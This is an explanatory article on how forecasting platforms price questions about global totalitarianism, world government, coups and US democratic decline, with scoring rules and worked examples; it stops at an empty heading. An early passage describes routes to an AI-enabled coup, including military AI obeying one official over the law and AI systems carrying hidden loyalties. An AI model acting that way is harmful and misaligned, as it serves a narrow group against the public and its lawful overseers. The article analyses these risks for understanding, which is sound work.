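# Forecasting-platform questions on AI-enabled authoritarianism and concentrated control

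## How forecasting platforms produce a probability

Forecasting platforms are websites and contests that ask many people how likely a future event is, combine their answers into one number, and score each person once the outcome is clear. Most questions are about sport, elections, prices and wars. A small number are about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could help a person, a company or a government take control of a country or the world. The percentage shown for such a question depends on the exact event it names, the rules for settling it, the people who answered and what they stood to gain.

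### Three different outcomes

People discussing AI and political power often confuse three outcomes. In global totalitarianism, one regime rules all or nearly all of humanity and controls public and private life. In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group seizes power, relying on advanced AI in place of human supporters. In single-actor dominance, one company, state or small group holds too much economic or military power for everyone else to check.

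A coup of this kind could happen in one mid-sized country and change little elsewhere. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several routes to such a coup: military AI systems that obey a single official instead of the law, systems with a hidden loyalty to a company or person, and systems that an attacker hacks. Any of these could give someone control of a government, but would not by itself give them control of the world, because no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions.

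A question about coups would resolve No if AI companies gained dominance without one. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a US company builds the first AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists, wins three of nine seats on a government council, and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, its executives and those of another AI company could seize the council outright, but they don't need to.

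Global totalitarianism is harder to separate from dominance, since a regime that ruled everyone would be dominant by definition. It could still arise without AI, a coup, or any company or state being far ahead beforehand, if governments joined a world federation that later turned repressive.

Some definitions span all three. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* requires an actor with enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people" in a lasting way that nobody can contest or reverse. A company that outproduced all its rivals for five years and then lost its lead might count as dominant without meeting that definition, so dominance and extreme power concentration should have different probabilities.

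### From a draft to a number

Any logged-in user can propose a question on Metaculus, a platform founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Moderators select and edit the proposals. Most of the work in writing a question goes into the resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as Yes or No. If the question is "Will a military coup remove the government of a certain country before 2030?", the criteria need to cover whether a coup counts if the president flees but parliament keeps sitting, and which news sources suffice. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, and they override any conflicting background text. On Metaculus, "before 2030" means before midnight Coordinated Universal Time at the start of January 1, 2030.

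Making a question more precise can narrow what it measures. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and prefers one that asks for the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Anyone can look up the answer to the second. But the score can stay high while power shifts in ways that the report's compilers do not measure, and they could stop publishing it.

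Once the question opens, staff avoid changing its wording, because people have already answered it. Forecasters enter a probability and can revise it until the question closes. Metaculus hides the combined forecast at first so that the earliest answers do not anchor later ones. It then shows the community prediction, which is a weighted median. The platform takes each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, so that newer forecasts count for more. It leaves out forecasts by bots unless a user chooses to include them.

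A worked example from Metaculus shows that the combined forecast can change even when nobody changes their mind. Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins with 20%, and the median falls to 60%. Bailey then withdraws, leaving 80% and 20%, and the median falls to 50%. Forecasts also lapse by default after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless their owners renew them. On a 25-year question, a forecast can therefore stand for two and a half years without its owner revisiting it.

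A question stops taking forecasts when it closes, and it resolves when its answer is settled, sometimes much later. The resolver is the person, panel, platform or data source that determines the answer. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. They can resolve it as Yes or No, mark it Ambiguous if the facts are too unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question's assumptions have failed. Forecasters receive no score for ambiguous or annulled questions. Annulment is also routine for conditional questions, which count only if some earlier event happens. For example, if forecasters estimate the chance of a coup given that a certain election takes place, and the election never does, the platform annuls that forecast.

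### What forecasters stand to gain

Metaculus forecasters do not bet money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says their motives include leaderboards, medals, tournament prizes, curiosity and the wish to contribute to a public resource. It also reports that when the community prediction is 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. That record can cover only questions that have resolved.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that would pay one dollar sells for 6 cents, someone who believes the chance is 10% expects to gain 4 cents by buying it. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and the price where trading settles is treated as the market's probability. When buyers offer 5 cents and sellers ask for 9, the probability is usually taken to be the midpoint, 7%.

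Polymarket and Kalshi run such markets with real money. According to the magazine Asterisk (2026), they now handle billions of dollars of trades a month, though about 90% of Kalshi's volume comes from sports betting. Both companies choose which questions to list with bettors in mind. Manifold uses play money and lets its users create the markets, so it can host questions that no commercial exchange would list. The creator usually settles the market too. One Manifold market, *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, stood at 60% with 43 traders at one point before its deadline. Its creator had promised to resolve it to their own degree of belief if no clear result came in, so traders were partly forecasting one person's opinion.

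Research tournaments recruit their forecasters and follow them over time. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* used data from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament whose organisers gave participants psychological tests before they began forecasting. Intelligence consistently predicted accuracy, and past performance also helped predict it as results accumulated. The best-known research tournament, the Good Judgment Project, gave the top 2% of its participants the title of superforecaster. The term now refers to generalists with strong records on short-term questions. Organisers of later studies could ask these people much longer-range questions, for which no comparable record exists.

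### Why honest reporting pays

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. One obvious rule, which gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened, rewards them for exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the roll of a die. Someone who knows that a six has a one-in-six chance averages 0.72 points by forecasting 17% and 0.80 by forecasting 5%.

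Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their true belief. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, state the condition formally. Let R(y, x) be the score for reporting probability y when the outcome is x, with x = 1 for Yes and x = 0 for No. The rule is strictly proper if, for every belief p and every report y other than p,

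E[R(p, X)] > E[R(y, X)],

where X equals 1 with probability p.

Two such rules dominate the field. The Brier score is a penalty, (y − x)², so lower is better. A forecaster who believes p and reports y expects a penalty of

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = (y − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the reported probability, and the first is zero only when y = p. The logarithmic score is ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, and zero is perfect. Metaculus rescales this into a Baseline score, 100 × (1 + log₂ q), which is 0 for a forecast of 50% and close to +100 when the forecaster was nearly certain of the correct outcome.

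Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of Yes is 80%. The Baseline figures below come from Metaculus, and the Brier column follows from the formula above.

| Reported probability | Baseline score if Yes | Baseline score if No | Expected Baseline score | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +48 | −74 | +24 | 0.170 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 | 0.160 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | +21 | 0.170 |
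| 99% | +99 | −564 | −34 | 0.196 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. This result assumes that they will be scored whatever the outcome, so it can fail if a Yes would prevent anyone from resolving the question.

For rare events, forecasters gain little by reporting the probability they believe, even when the question is certain to be resolved. On Metaculus, a forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance expects about 92 Baseline points for forecasting 1% and about 90 for forecasting 0.1%, the lowest probability the platform accepts. The 0.1% forecast scores slightly better in the 99 cases out of 100 when the event doesn't happen, but it scores −897 instead of −564 when the event does happen. A forecaster who answers a handful of questions about world dictatorship will probably never see such an event happen, so the scores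 can do little to distinguish a careful 1% from a careless 0.1%.

Prizes can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Witkowski and colleagues imagine two forecasters competing for a single prize, one who believes an event is 80% likely and one who believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports more than 90% while the other stays at 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 contest on US college basketball said he used a similar strategy, modelling his competitors' likely entries as well as the games and then picking the submission most likely to win a prize.

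Metaculus tournaments reduce the problem by dividing the prize among winners. A Peer score is a forecaster's logarithmic score minus the average of everyone else's, and each winner's share grows with the square of their total Peer score. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Ordinary scores average over the whole life of a question, but *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) announced a $10,000 prize pool for forecasts as they stood on January 17, with no contest credit for later updates.

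### Reading a displayed forecast

A forecast might read "3% (1%–8%), 420 forecasters". The 3% is the median, with half the weight of opinion below it and half above. On a yes-or-no question, the range in brackets usually marks the middle half of the individual answers, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. This range measures how much forecasters disagree rather than the margin of error, so forecasters who share a mistake will produce a narrow range around the wrong answer. On a question that asks for a date or a quantity, each person submits a probability distribution, and the bracketed figures are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the combined distribution.

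A median can hide disagreement among forecasters. If nine of 16 forecasters say 1% and seven say 30%, the median is 1%, while the mean is almost 14%. If two of the nine switch to 30%, the median rises to 30%. Percentages for related questions may also be inconsistent with each other. When Metaculus groups separate questions on one page, their medians can add up to more or less than 100% even when only one of the outcomes can occur.

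Markets report volume, the total value of the trades. A large volume may come from only a few people. In an Asterisk article, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus examined 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket markets on potentially useful subjects. Higher volume was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, roughly a quarter of the sample, but shorter markets showed no statistically significant link. Markets with little trading can be very inaccurate. Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets averaged about $8,000 each in volume, and one of them put the chance of a surge in German cases at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived and the answer became Yes.

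The median is less certain when there are fewer forecasters. If the participants are treated as random draws from a larger pool of possible forecasters, and their answers are weighted equally, the pool's true median can be estimated as a range. With 16 participants, it lies between the fourth-lowest and fourth-highest answers with about 98% confidence, a range that covers more than half of the answers. With 1,900 participants, the range at the same confidence runs only from about the 47th to the 53rd percentile of answers. A shift from 2% to 4% in the small group may therefore reflect only who took part that week.

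Recency weighting narrows the larger crowd's advantage. Under the e^√n formula, the newest four of 16 forecasts carry about half the total weight, and so do the newest 60 or so of 1,900. The larger crowd is still much steadier, but only as steady as a group of hundreds at most. The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not the time between them, so the newest forecasts on a neglected question may be months old.

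Skill only partly makes up for having fewer forecasters. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, a Metaculus employee's analysis of the platform's yes-or-no questions, compared small groups with strong past records against everyone else. The best five did worse on average than the rest of the crowd. The best 30 did better, but only on questions with fewer than 200 participants, and they never clearly beat the full crowd that included them. These results do not establish how 16 superforecasters who study and debate a question for weeks would compare with 1,900 volunteers. A larger crowd also does not correct an error that its members share. If all 1,900 rely on the same few essays about AI, their median will be stable but may still be wrong.

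## Questions about a world government and global dictatorship

People who write forecasting questions about a global dictatorship have to choose a measurable proxy, such as the share of humanity under one government or the number of countries below some score on a democracy index, because no public record shows whether the world has fallen under a single dictatorship. The choice of proxy can change the forecast as much as any disagreement about politics.

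### One government over 80% of the world

Metaculus' *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* is the closest thing to a running forecast of world rule. In December 2024 the community prediction was 6% from 145 forecasters, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 2% to 16.7%. By October 2025 the prediction was 7% from 147 forecasters. The rise carries little information because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. The newest two of 147 forecasts get almost 9% of the total weight, so two new forecasters could have moved the median by a point.

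A government has to pass both thresholds in the question's title, and they are high. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, counted 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's population, so a ruler who took over all of them would still fall short of the 80% population threshold. That threshold would also exclude a regime that ruled only a tenth of the world's people, even if its automated factories made 90% of the world's goods.

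Four imagined outcomes show how far the wording is from global totalitarianism.

| Outcome before 2100 | Meets the title's wording? | Global totalitarianism? |
|---|---|---|
| A democratic federation governs every country | Yes | No |
| A totalitarian bloc rules 60% of humanity | No | No, though nearly 5 billion people live under it |
| Several allied dictatorships divide the world | No | No, because no single regime rules |
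| One totalitarian regime rules everyone from 2060 to 2070 | Depends on the meaning of "by" | Yes, for ten years |

The federation case depends on what "govern" means. A world body that collected taxes and ran a police force would presumably qualify, while a United Nations with a larger budget would not. Many arrangements fall between these two, such as those in which member states keep their own armies or a right to leave. The ten-year regime qualifies if "by 2100" means at any time before 2100, but not if the government must still be in place when 2100 begins.

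The title doesn't mention repression, permanence or AI. People who write about the long-term future call a world order with one decision-making agency at the top a "singleton". An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists both global democracy and global totalitarianism as possible forms. The 80% question is just as broad, and it also covers very different causes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, grows into a world government. Someone who expects that and someone who expects nation states to merge slowly could both enter 6%.

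### From 6% to a probability of global totalitarianism

Getting from a world government to a totalitarian one takes a second number:

P(totalitarian world government) = P(world government) × P(totalitarian, given a world government).

If the second factor, the chance that a world government would be totalitarian, is 30%, the result is 0.06 × 0.30 = 1.8%. The 30% is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. A forecaster at the lower quartile (2%) who puts the second factor at 10% gets 0.2%. A forecaster at the upper quartile (16.7%) who puts it at 50% gets about 8.4%, roughly 40 times as much.

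The two factors are also linked. The 80,000 Hours profile on "stable totalitarianism" says a totalitarian regime could come to dominate much of the world by force or the threat of force, or by taking control of a great power or a future world government. A forecaster who reaches 6% by imagining conquest should choose a higher second factor than one who imagines treaties. Even for a federation formed by treaty, the second factor should cover its whole life, not just its founding, because a totalitarian movement could capture it later.

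Estimating the chance of a permanent regime would require a third factor, the probability that a totalitarian world government lasts. 80,000 Hours uses "stable" only for regimes that last centuries or millennia, and the economist Bryan Caplan's 5% estimate is also for a world totalitarian government that survives for at least a thousand years. If one in 20 totalitarian world governments lasted that long, the 1.8% would fall to 0.09%.

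This calculation leaves out several possibilities. A regime could take over the world after 2100. It could also rule through client states that kept their own flags and parliaments, so that no single government formally met the 80% threshold. The calculation also excludes the 60% bloc and the allied dictatorships, although life under them might be no freer. It excludes the case that 80,000 Hours thinks may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, in which a totalitarian group takes over one of today's most powerful countries and stays there. Only some of these omissions make 1.8% too low as an estimate of *global* totalitarianism, since the others fall outside that definition, but together they make it a poor estimate of the chance that much of humanity ends up under lasting tyranny.

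### Counting people under authoritarian rule

Other questions measure repression directly, whether or not one regime is responsible. Most rely on a published index. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), from the research arm of The Economist Group, covers 167 countries and territories and scores each out of 10 on elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. It classes those scoring 8 or more as full democracies, from 6 up to 8 as flawed democracies, from 4 up to 6 as hybrid regimes, and below 4 as authoritarian regimes.

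Manifold's *Will 40% of world's population or more live in authoritarian regimes before 2030?* resolves Yes if any 2020s edition of the EIU's Democracy Index puts the share at 40% or higher. When the 2023 edition was the latest, the market stood at 82% with seven traders. The share in that edition was already 39.4%, so the high probability doesn't imply that traders expected democratic collapse. In the 2025 edition, EIU put the share at 39.2%, spread over 61 separate governments. A single hybrid regime with about 65 million people could raise it to 40% if its score fell below 4.0.

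Past editions suggest this is quite likely. The share rose by more than 0.8 points, the size of the remaining gap, in five of the 13 years from 2011 to 2023. If each of the four remaining editions had the same five-in-13 chance, at least one would show such a rise about 86% of the time. This estimate is crude because a fall in one year would widen the gap for the next, but it is close to the traders' 82%. If the market's creator had set the threshold at 39%, the 2023 edition would have resolved the question immediately.

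Manifold's *Will half of the world's population or more live in democracies before 2030?* stood at 21% with six traders. The index put the share at 49.4% in 2020, so a threshold of 49% would have produced a Yes in the decade's first edition. By 2025 the share had fallen to 45.0%.

Changing the index matters even more than moving the threshold. EIU and V-Dem describe the same world in the same year:

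| Measure for 2025 | Share of world population |
|---|---|
| V-Dem: closed autocracies only | 28% |
| EIU: authoritarian regimes | 39.2% |
| V-Dem: all autocracies | 74% |
| EIU: full and flawed democracies | 45.0% |
| V-Dem: all democracies | 26% |

V-Dem divides countries into democracies and autocracies, with no hybrid class, and counts India as an autocracy, while EIU counts it as a flawed democracy. Adding EIU's hybrid regimes (15.7%) and India (roughly 18%) to its authoritarian total gives about 73%, close to V-Dem's figure. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how the two organisations classify hybrid regimes and India.

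This affects how to read Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy in 2040?* (2021), whose title doesn't name an index. In January 2025 the Metaculus median was 53.5% from 27 forecasters, with quartiles of 42.6% and 63.7%, and by October it was 52.5% from 29. That would be a modest recovery from EIU's 45%, but a doubling in 15 years from V-Dem's 26%. The same ambiguity could affect questions that add a condition about AI, such as will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (2024).

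An index can also reclassify a country. On another question, Metaculus forecasters put the number of people in liberal democracies in 2025 at 1.09 billion. V-Dem's count for that year was 0.6 billion, after it removed the United States, with 343 million people, from the category. EIU lowered the US score too, but by only 0.2 points, and wrote that a fall to hybrid status would be surprising. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, which can change the scores for past years, so a question that relies on it should specify which edition counts.

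Both organisations depend on expert judgement, and V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. In *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds most accusations of bias against democracy indices relatively weak, but doubts that ratings based on expert opinion will persuade a sceptic. This matters for resolution because a trader who loses on a reclassification may feel that it reflects a change in the raters rather than in the country.

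### When most of the West stops being democratic

Manifold's play-money market *Will the majority of Western democracies cease to be de facto democratic by 2034?* has some of the most careful criteria on this subject. It was prompted by an essay by Alyssa Vance, who thought it quite likely that most democratic Western countries would become fascist dictatorships within a decade. The market's creator took a list of Western countries from the political scientist Samuel Huntington and removed microstates, which left 30. The market resolves Yes if any edition of the EIU index up to 2033 rates a majority of them as hybrid or authoritarian. After the first of 11 annual checks, none had received either rating, and the price was 6% with 90 traders.

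This test is looser than Vance's claim because a hybrid regime need not be fascist or even a dictatorship. But it is also much stricter, because it counts countries and so gives Iceland the same weight as the US. One trader noted that France, the United States, Sweden, Italy, Austria and every formerly communist country on the list could all turn fascist and the answer would still be No. Those are 14 of the 30 countries, with well over half the group's population.

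The creator planned for border changes in detail. For example, if Tasmania left Australia, it would count as 2.1% of a country. The plan for losing the index is less specific. If EIU stops publishing it or significantly changes its method, the creator will discuss the alternatives with traders and use the next best one. Some traders worried less about the index disappearing than about a dictatorship corrupting it. One said, partly as a joke, that they were betting that an index published in a fascist state would rate that state as democratic.

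### Asking how long a regime will last

A question about a single year can't distinguish a brief dictatorship from an entrenched one. Metaculus user Arkhos asked about duration in *Will the Communist Party of China continuously control the Chinese government*, with 2100 as the end date. The community prediction was 31% around September 2024 and 25% in December, when the quartiles were 9% and 41.1%. Both figures came from 24 forecasters, so the fall could reflect a few people revising their answers or letting them lapse.

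Because of the word "continuously", the question resolves No if the party loses power even once, including if it returns a year later, but can't resolve Yes until 2100. If the party faced the same risk every year, a 25% chance of lasting 75 years would correspond to a 1.8% annual chance of losing control. At that rate, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about one in 100 million. Anyone who gives stable totalitarianism a meaningful probability must therefore expect the annual risk to fall substantially. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could lower it by helping a ruler hold off rivals, suppress resistance and solve the problem of succession.

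The question still does not measure totalitarianism, because it would resolve Yes whether the party relaxed or tightened its control over private life, as long as the party remained in charge. The same wording would work for a world government if one ever formed.

### Totalitarianism and lock-in by name

Neither Metaculus nor Manifold appears to have a question on whether global totalitarianism, or any permanent lock-in of one regime, will happen, although Metaculus has forecasts for a broader scenario called "AI-Dystopia". Manifold does have a related market on funding, *Will stable-totalitarianism prevention get $10m+ from EA funders before 2030?*, which stood at 54% with seven traders. Its creator plans to add up public grants from effective altruist funders for projects mainly about the risk. A high probability on this market could mean that funders take the risk seriously, but it doesn't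 measure how likely stable totalitarianism is.

Questions about singletons are closer to this topic, and their forecasts are far higher. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton (as opposed to a multipolar world)?* (2023) stood at 50% in February 2025, with the middle half of its 54 forecasters between 17% and 74%. By November, it stood at 33% with 59 forecasters. "Transformative" usually means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. On Manifold, a market on whether a lone superintelligence will become a singleton, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, stood at 64% with 18 traders. However, its full text requires only that the system become more powerful than any single government, so an AI could meet that test and still be weaker than several governments acting together. The market closes in 2300, and its creator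 will resolve it by personal judgement.

A 33% chance of a singleton and a 7% chance of one government over most of humanity can both be right, because a singleton only has to make the world behave roughly like a single agent and need not be a government. If transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving before the singleton question resolves in 2050, and leads to a singleton in 33% of those cases, the overall chance of a singleton is about 26%. But for the 7% to be right too, no more than about a quarter of those singletons could be governments that rule 80% of the world's people and economy.

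## Questions about coups and dictatorship in one country

Coups are easier to forecast than world governments because they happen often enough for forecasters to learn from past cases. Soldiers have overthrown a government somewhere in most recent years, and journalists usually establish within days whether a coup attempt succeeded.

### Coups that the news can settle

*Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2025), a question from the American research organisation RAND's Forecasting Initiative, covers a six-month period. A coup succeeds under its criteria if the plotters remove the leadership, control the government and the military, and stay in power "without immediate and significant resistance". A leader's refusal to leave after losing a free election also counts, but civil wars, popular uprisings and legal changes that weaken democracy do not. If the outcome is unclear at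 first, RAND keeps the question open. It later dates the answer to the day the coup began and leaves out forecasts made after that day, so that forecasters earn no points for predicting a coup already in the news.

The answer was Yes. Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, declared that a coup was under way and fled, and an elite army unit called CAPSAT announced that it had taken power. RAND's resolution note gives the date as "Sunday, 12 September 2025", but September 12 was a Friday. The correct month is almost certainly October, because October 12 was a Sunday and the question closed that day. The final crowd forecast was 28%, from 69 forecasters.

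RAND's background text lists nine coups in seven African countries since 2020. If coups continued at that rate and happened independently, the chance of at least one in a six-month period would be about 58%. But the latest coup listed was in 2023, which was a good reason to forecast a lower probability.

Questions with forecasts close to 28% have resolved both Yes and No. The Metaculus question *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America* (2025) had a deadline of May 1, 2025. Its 22 forecasters gave 25%, and it resolved No. Another Metaculus question asked about a coup in either region by February 1, 2026, if the US attacked Venezuela first. Its six forecasters gave 24%, and it resolved Yes. Even if these two forecasts and the 28% one were exactly right and the events were independent, two or more would resolve Yes about 16% of the time. A hundred results could show that crowds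 underestimate coups, but three are too few.

It is harder to forecast which country will have a coup than which continent will. Madagascar had a coup in October 2025, but in March it was not among the 20 countries with the highest prices on Manifold's *Which country will have a coup d'état during 2025*. The United States was third at 12%, above Mali, Niger and Sudan, all of which had had coups since 2020. The market had only 31 traders, and its high ranking of the United States is a reason for caution about other small Manifold markets on American politics.

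Metaculus has a question on which countries will have a successful coup before 2040. Manifold's *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* copies its criteria, and at one point stood at 85% for Syria and 41% for Russia, with 49 traders. A country resolves Yes if most of 14 named organisations, including the BBC, Al Jazeera, Russia's TASS and the United Nations, unambiguously report a successful coup there. Plotters often take over the local media, so the criteria exclude organisations from the country itself. For a coup in the United States, this would exclude the Associated Press and the Institute for the Study of War, and seven of the remaining 12 organisations would have to report it.

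The exclusion works as long as a coup in one country leaves newsrooms elsewhere free. A more ordinary weakness is that an organisation that publishes nothing counts towards No, and the *Jerusalem Post* might never mention a coup in a small African state. Sources can also have reasons to avoid the word "coup". RAND counts the Chadian army's takeover in 2021 as a coup, but the US government declined to call it one. Doing so would have forced it to stop security aid to an ally.

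### A 9% forecast that came true

Metaculus' *Will the Coup-o-meter enter "Attempted Coup" or "Coup" territory* (2020) was about the reading of a dial on a website. When the question closed on January 1, 2021, the community prediction was 9% from 96 forecasters, with the middle half of forecasts between 5% and 18%. Five days later, a crowd stormed the US Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes, and the question resolved Yes.

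Dissent & Company, a group of designers and organisers, ran the Coup-o-meter (2021) as a campaigning tool. The group followed verified news stories and moved the dial according to its own judgement of "trends and momentum". Forecasters therefore had to predict both events and how activists would describe them. An attempted coup was enough for a Yes.

A more academic source would have resolved the question the same way. The Cline Center (2021), a research institute at the University of Illinois that catalogues coups, at first found the evidence ambiguous on two of its five criteria. On January 27, five days before the question's deadline, it classified the attack as an attempted coup. The Cline Center (2022) later revised the classification to reflect participants' different actions.

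If a crowd's 9% forecasts are accurate, about one in 11 of those events will happen, so a single Yes is weak evidence that the crowd forecasts badly. Someone might start out thinking that the true chance was four times as likely to be 9% as 30%. A Yes is 3.3 times as probable if the chance was 30%, so their odds in favour of 9% fall substantially, from 4 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, but 9% remains slightly more likely. The result counts much more heavily against anyone who had forecast 1%.

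Most forecasters thought a coup attempt was unlikely, but one happened within a week of their last forecasts. Because the attempt failed, the miss doesn't show how well the crowd would forecast a successful coup.

### Whether the United States becomes a dictatorship by 2100

Manifold's *Will the United States become a dictatorship by 2100?* copies its text from Metaculus question 15609. The Manifold market stood at 26% in November 2025, down from 31% in May, with 14 traders both times. The text quotes the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which defines dictatorship as absolute power "without effective constitutional limitations", but the answer depends on a checklist of six criteria. The question resolves Yes if the country meets two of them at any point before January 1, 2100.

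| Criterion | Could a lawful constitutional change meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Suspension or abolition of the Constitution for more than 365 days | Possibly, if a new constitution replaced it |
| 2. Suspension or abolition of Congress or the Supreme Court for more than 365 days | Yes, but only a drastic one |
| 3. Suspension or abolition of presidential term limits for any length of time | Yes, by repealing the 22nd Amendment |
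| 4. The president gains the ability to pass laws without the consent of Congress | Yes, by amendment |
| 5. A rating of "Not Free" from Freedom House or "Authoritarian Regime" from EIU | Not by itself |
| 6. The country becomes a one-party state according to Wikipedia | Not by itself |

No single criterion is enough for the question to resolve Yes. The third is the easiest to meet without any loss of democracy, since the Constitution had no presidential term limit until 1951. If Americans lawfully repealed the limit, only one more criterion would be needed. Another amendment letting the president make some laws by decree, as several democracies do, would meet it. The question would then resolve Yes even if voters could still remove the president at the next election.

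The checklist can also miss a dictatorship. A ruler could keep the Constitution, Congress, the courts and a compliant opposition party without being constrained by any of them. Freedom House or EIU would probably notice, which would meet the fifth criterion, but the ruler could still avoid meeting a second by obeying the term limit and governing through a loyal successor.

Requiring two criteria gives less protection against a false Yes than it seems to, because several of them would be met together. For example, abolishing the Constitution would also remove the term limit. The sixth criterion has a different problem because it relies on Wikipedia. In the comments on *Will the US experience a constitutional crisis*, an EA Forum post about another Manifold market, one reader objected that Wikipedia "is not an oracle" and called its editors Trump's political opponents. Another accepted that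 a question like this needs some media source. In this question, Wikipedia can satisfy only one of the two required criteria, so a biased article could not produce a Yes alone.

If the country breaks up, the question stays open as long as one successor state has 75% of the former population.

### Nine forecasts from October 2025

A 26% chance of dictatorship by 2100 is about 0.4% a year if spread evenly over the remaining 74 years. Forecasts for the next few years look far more alarming, largely because they measure other things. An EA Forum post, *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks* (2025), collected nine of these forecasts as of October 8, 2025.

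| Event, as the post describes it | Platform | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The US is not a democracy by 2030 | Metaculus | 25% |
| Trump is in power beyond 2028 | Metaculus | 3% |
| Trump wins the 2028 election | Polymarket | 3% |
| The US is still a liberal democracy, by V-Dem's measure, when Trump's term ends | Manifold | 61% |
| Trump seriously attempts a third term in 2028 | Manifold | 15% |
| Trump attempts to run for a third term in 2028 or 2032 | Manifold | 25% |
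| Trump's second term is the "end of Democracy as we know it" | Manifold | 48% |
| Civil war before 2031 | Metaculus | 4% |
| Civil war before 2030 | Manifold | 13% |

The 25% is a forecast about the EIU's index. A version of Manifold's *Will the Economist Intelligent Unit stop classifying the United States* with explicit criteria resolves Yes if any edition published before 2030 downgrades the country to a hybrid regime or worse (a score of 6.00 or below). It stood at 18% with 20 traders in the same month.

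Other forecasts on Metaculus make 25% look high. On questions listed beside *What will be the Democracy Index of the United States in 2040?* (2020), 94 forecasters expected a US score of 7.37 for 2026, with a lower quartile of 6.99, and 38 forecasters gave a 50% chance that the score would drop below 7 by 2040. The 25% is consistent with that 50% only if half of the futures in which the score drops below 7 by 2040 include a drop to 6 before 2030, which is possible but would be a very steep fall.

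The 3% forecast is specifically about Trump. The Metaculus question asks whether he will win the 2024 election "and retain supreme executive power past 2028", and in November 2025 the forecast was 2.5%, from 174 forecasters. His term runs until January 20, 2029, so read literally, the question would resolve Yes if he finished it. At 2.5%, forecasters evidently take it to mean staying in power after that term. On that reading, it would resolve No if he retired and a successor became a dictator, or if EIU downgraded the country and he then left on time. A 25% chance of a downgrade and a 3% chance of an extended presidency can therefore both be right.

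Manifold's *Will Trump 2.0 be the end of Democracy as we know it?* has by far the longest rules of the nine questions. A Yes normally requires both a qualifying event and two major news organisations declaring that democracy as Americans know it has ended. Qualifying events include ignoring a material Supreme Court order, mass arrests of political enemies, and extended martial law. An editorial board's opinion counts as a declaration, but a columnist's doesn't. The creator waives the media requirement if the US falls to 140th or lower in a world press freedom ranking, since there would then be no free press to make the declaration.

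A lawful change could also meet these rules. If an amendment let Trump run again and he became the nominee, the creator would count that as a qualifying event, reasoning that changing the rule for one person would amount to making him a king. The market could then resolve Yes even if Trump lost a fair election. It resolves No if he dies or leaves office before a qualifying event, whatever his successor does.

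In February 2025 the creator added a second route, for a gradual decline with no single crisis. It requires a dramatic fall in two of four democracy ratings. For EIU, the threshold is a score of 5.0 or less, one point below the level that would settle the Metaculus question. A trader who considered only EIU's index would give the Manifold question the lower probability. The 48% probably had more to do with the list of events, the creator's discretion and the dramatic title. One trader warned on an earlier version of the Manifold page that the criteria "have nothing to do with the title". The creator replied that they had explained in detail how they would resolve the question.

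The price on Manifold also fell from 43% with 545 traders in July 2025 to 25% with 757 traders by February 2026. A March 2026 follow-up, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, lists 26% for October 8, 2025, but the original collection lists 48%. A commenter corrected the follow-up, saying the price had been in the 40s, which fits the July figure better.

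A much milder decline counts under V-Dem's measure, because a country that stops being a *liberal* democracy can still be an electoral one. Nord and colleagues reported the US downgrade five months after the market stood at 61%. The market depends on the rating at the end of Trump's term, so the US could still regain its former status by then.

A loosely worded market can resolve several ways for the same year. In January 2026, Manifold's *Will the U.S. slide into the tenets of fascism*, with 48 traders, resolved Yes for "Authoritarian Leadership" and three other supposed tenets, but No for "Rejection of Pluralism and Democracy".

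### Objections from leading traders

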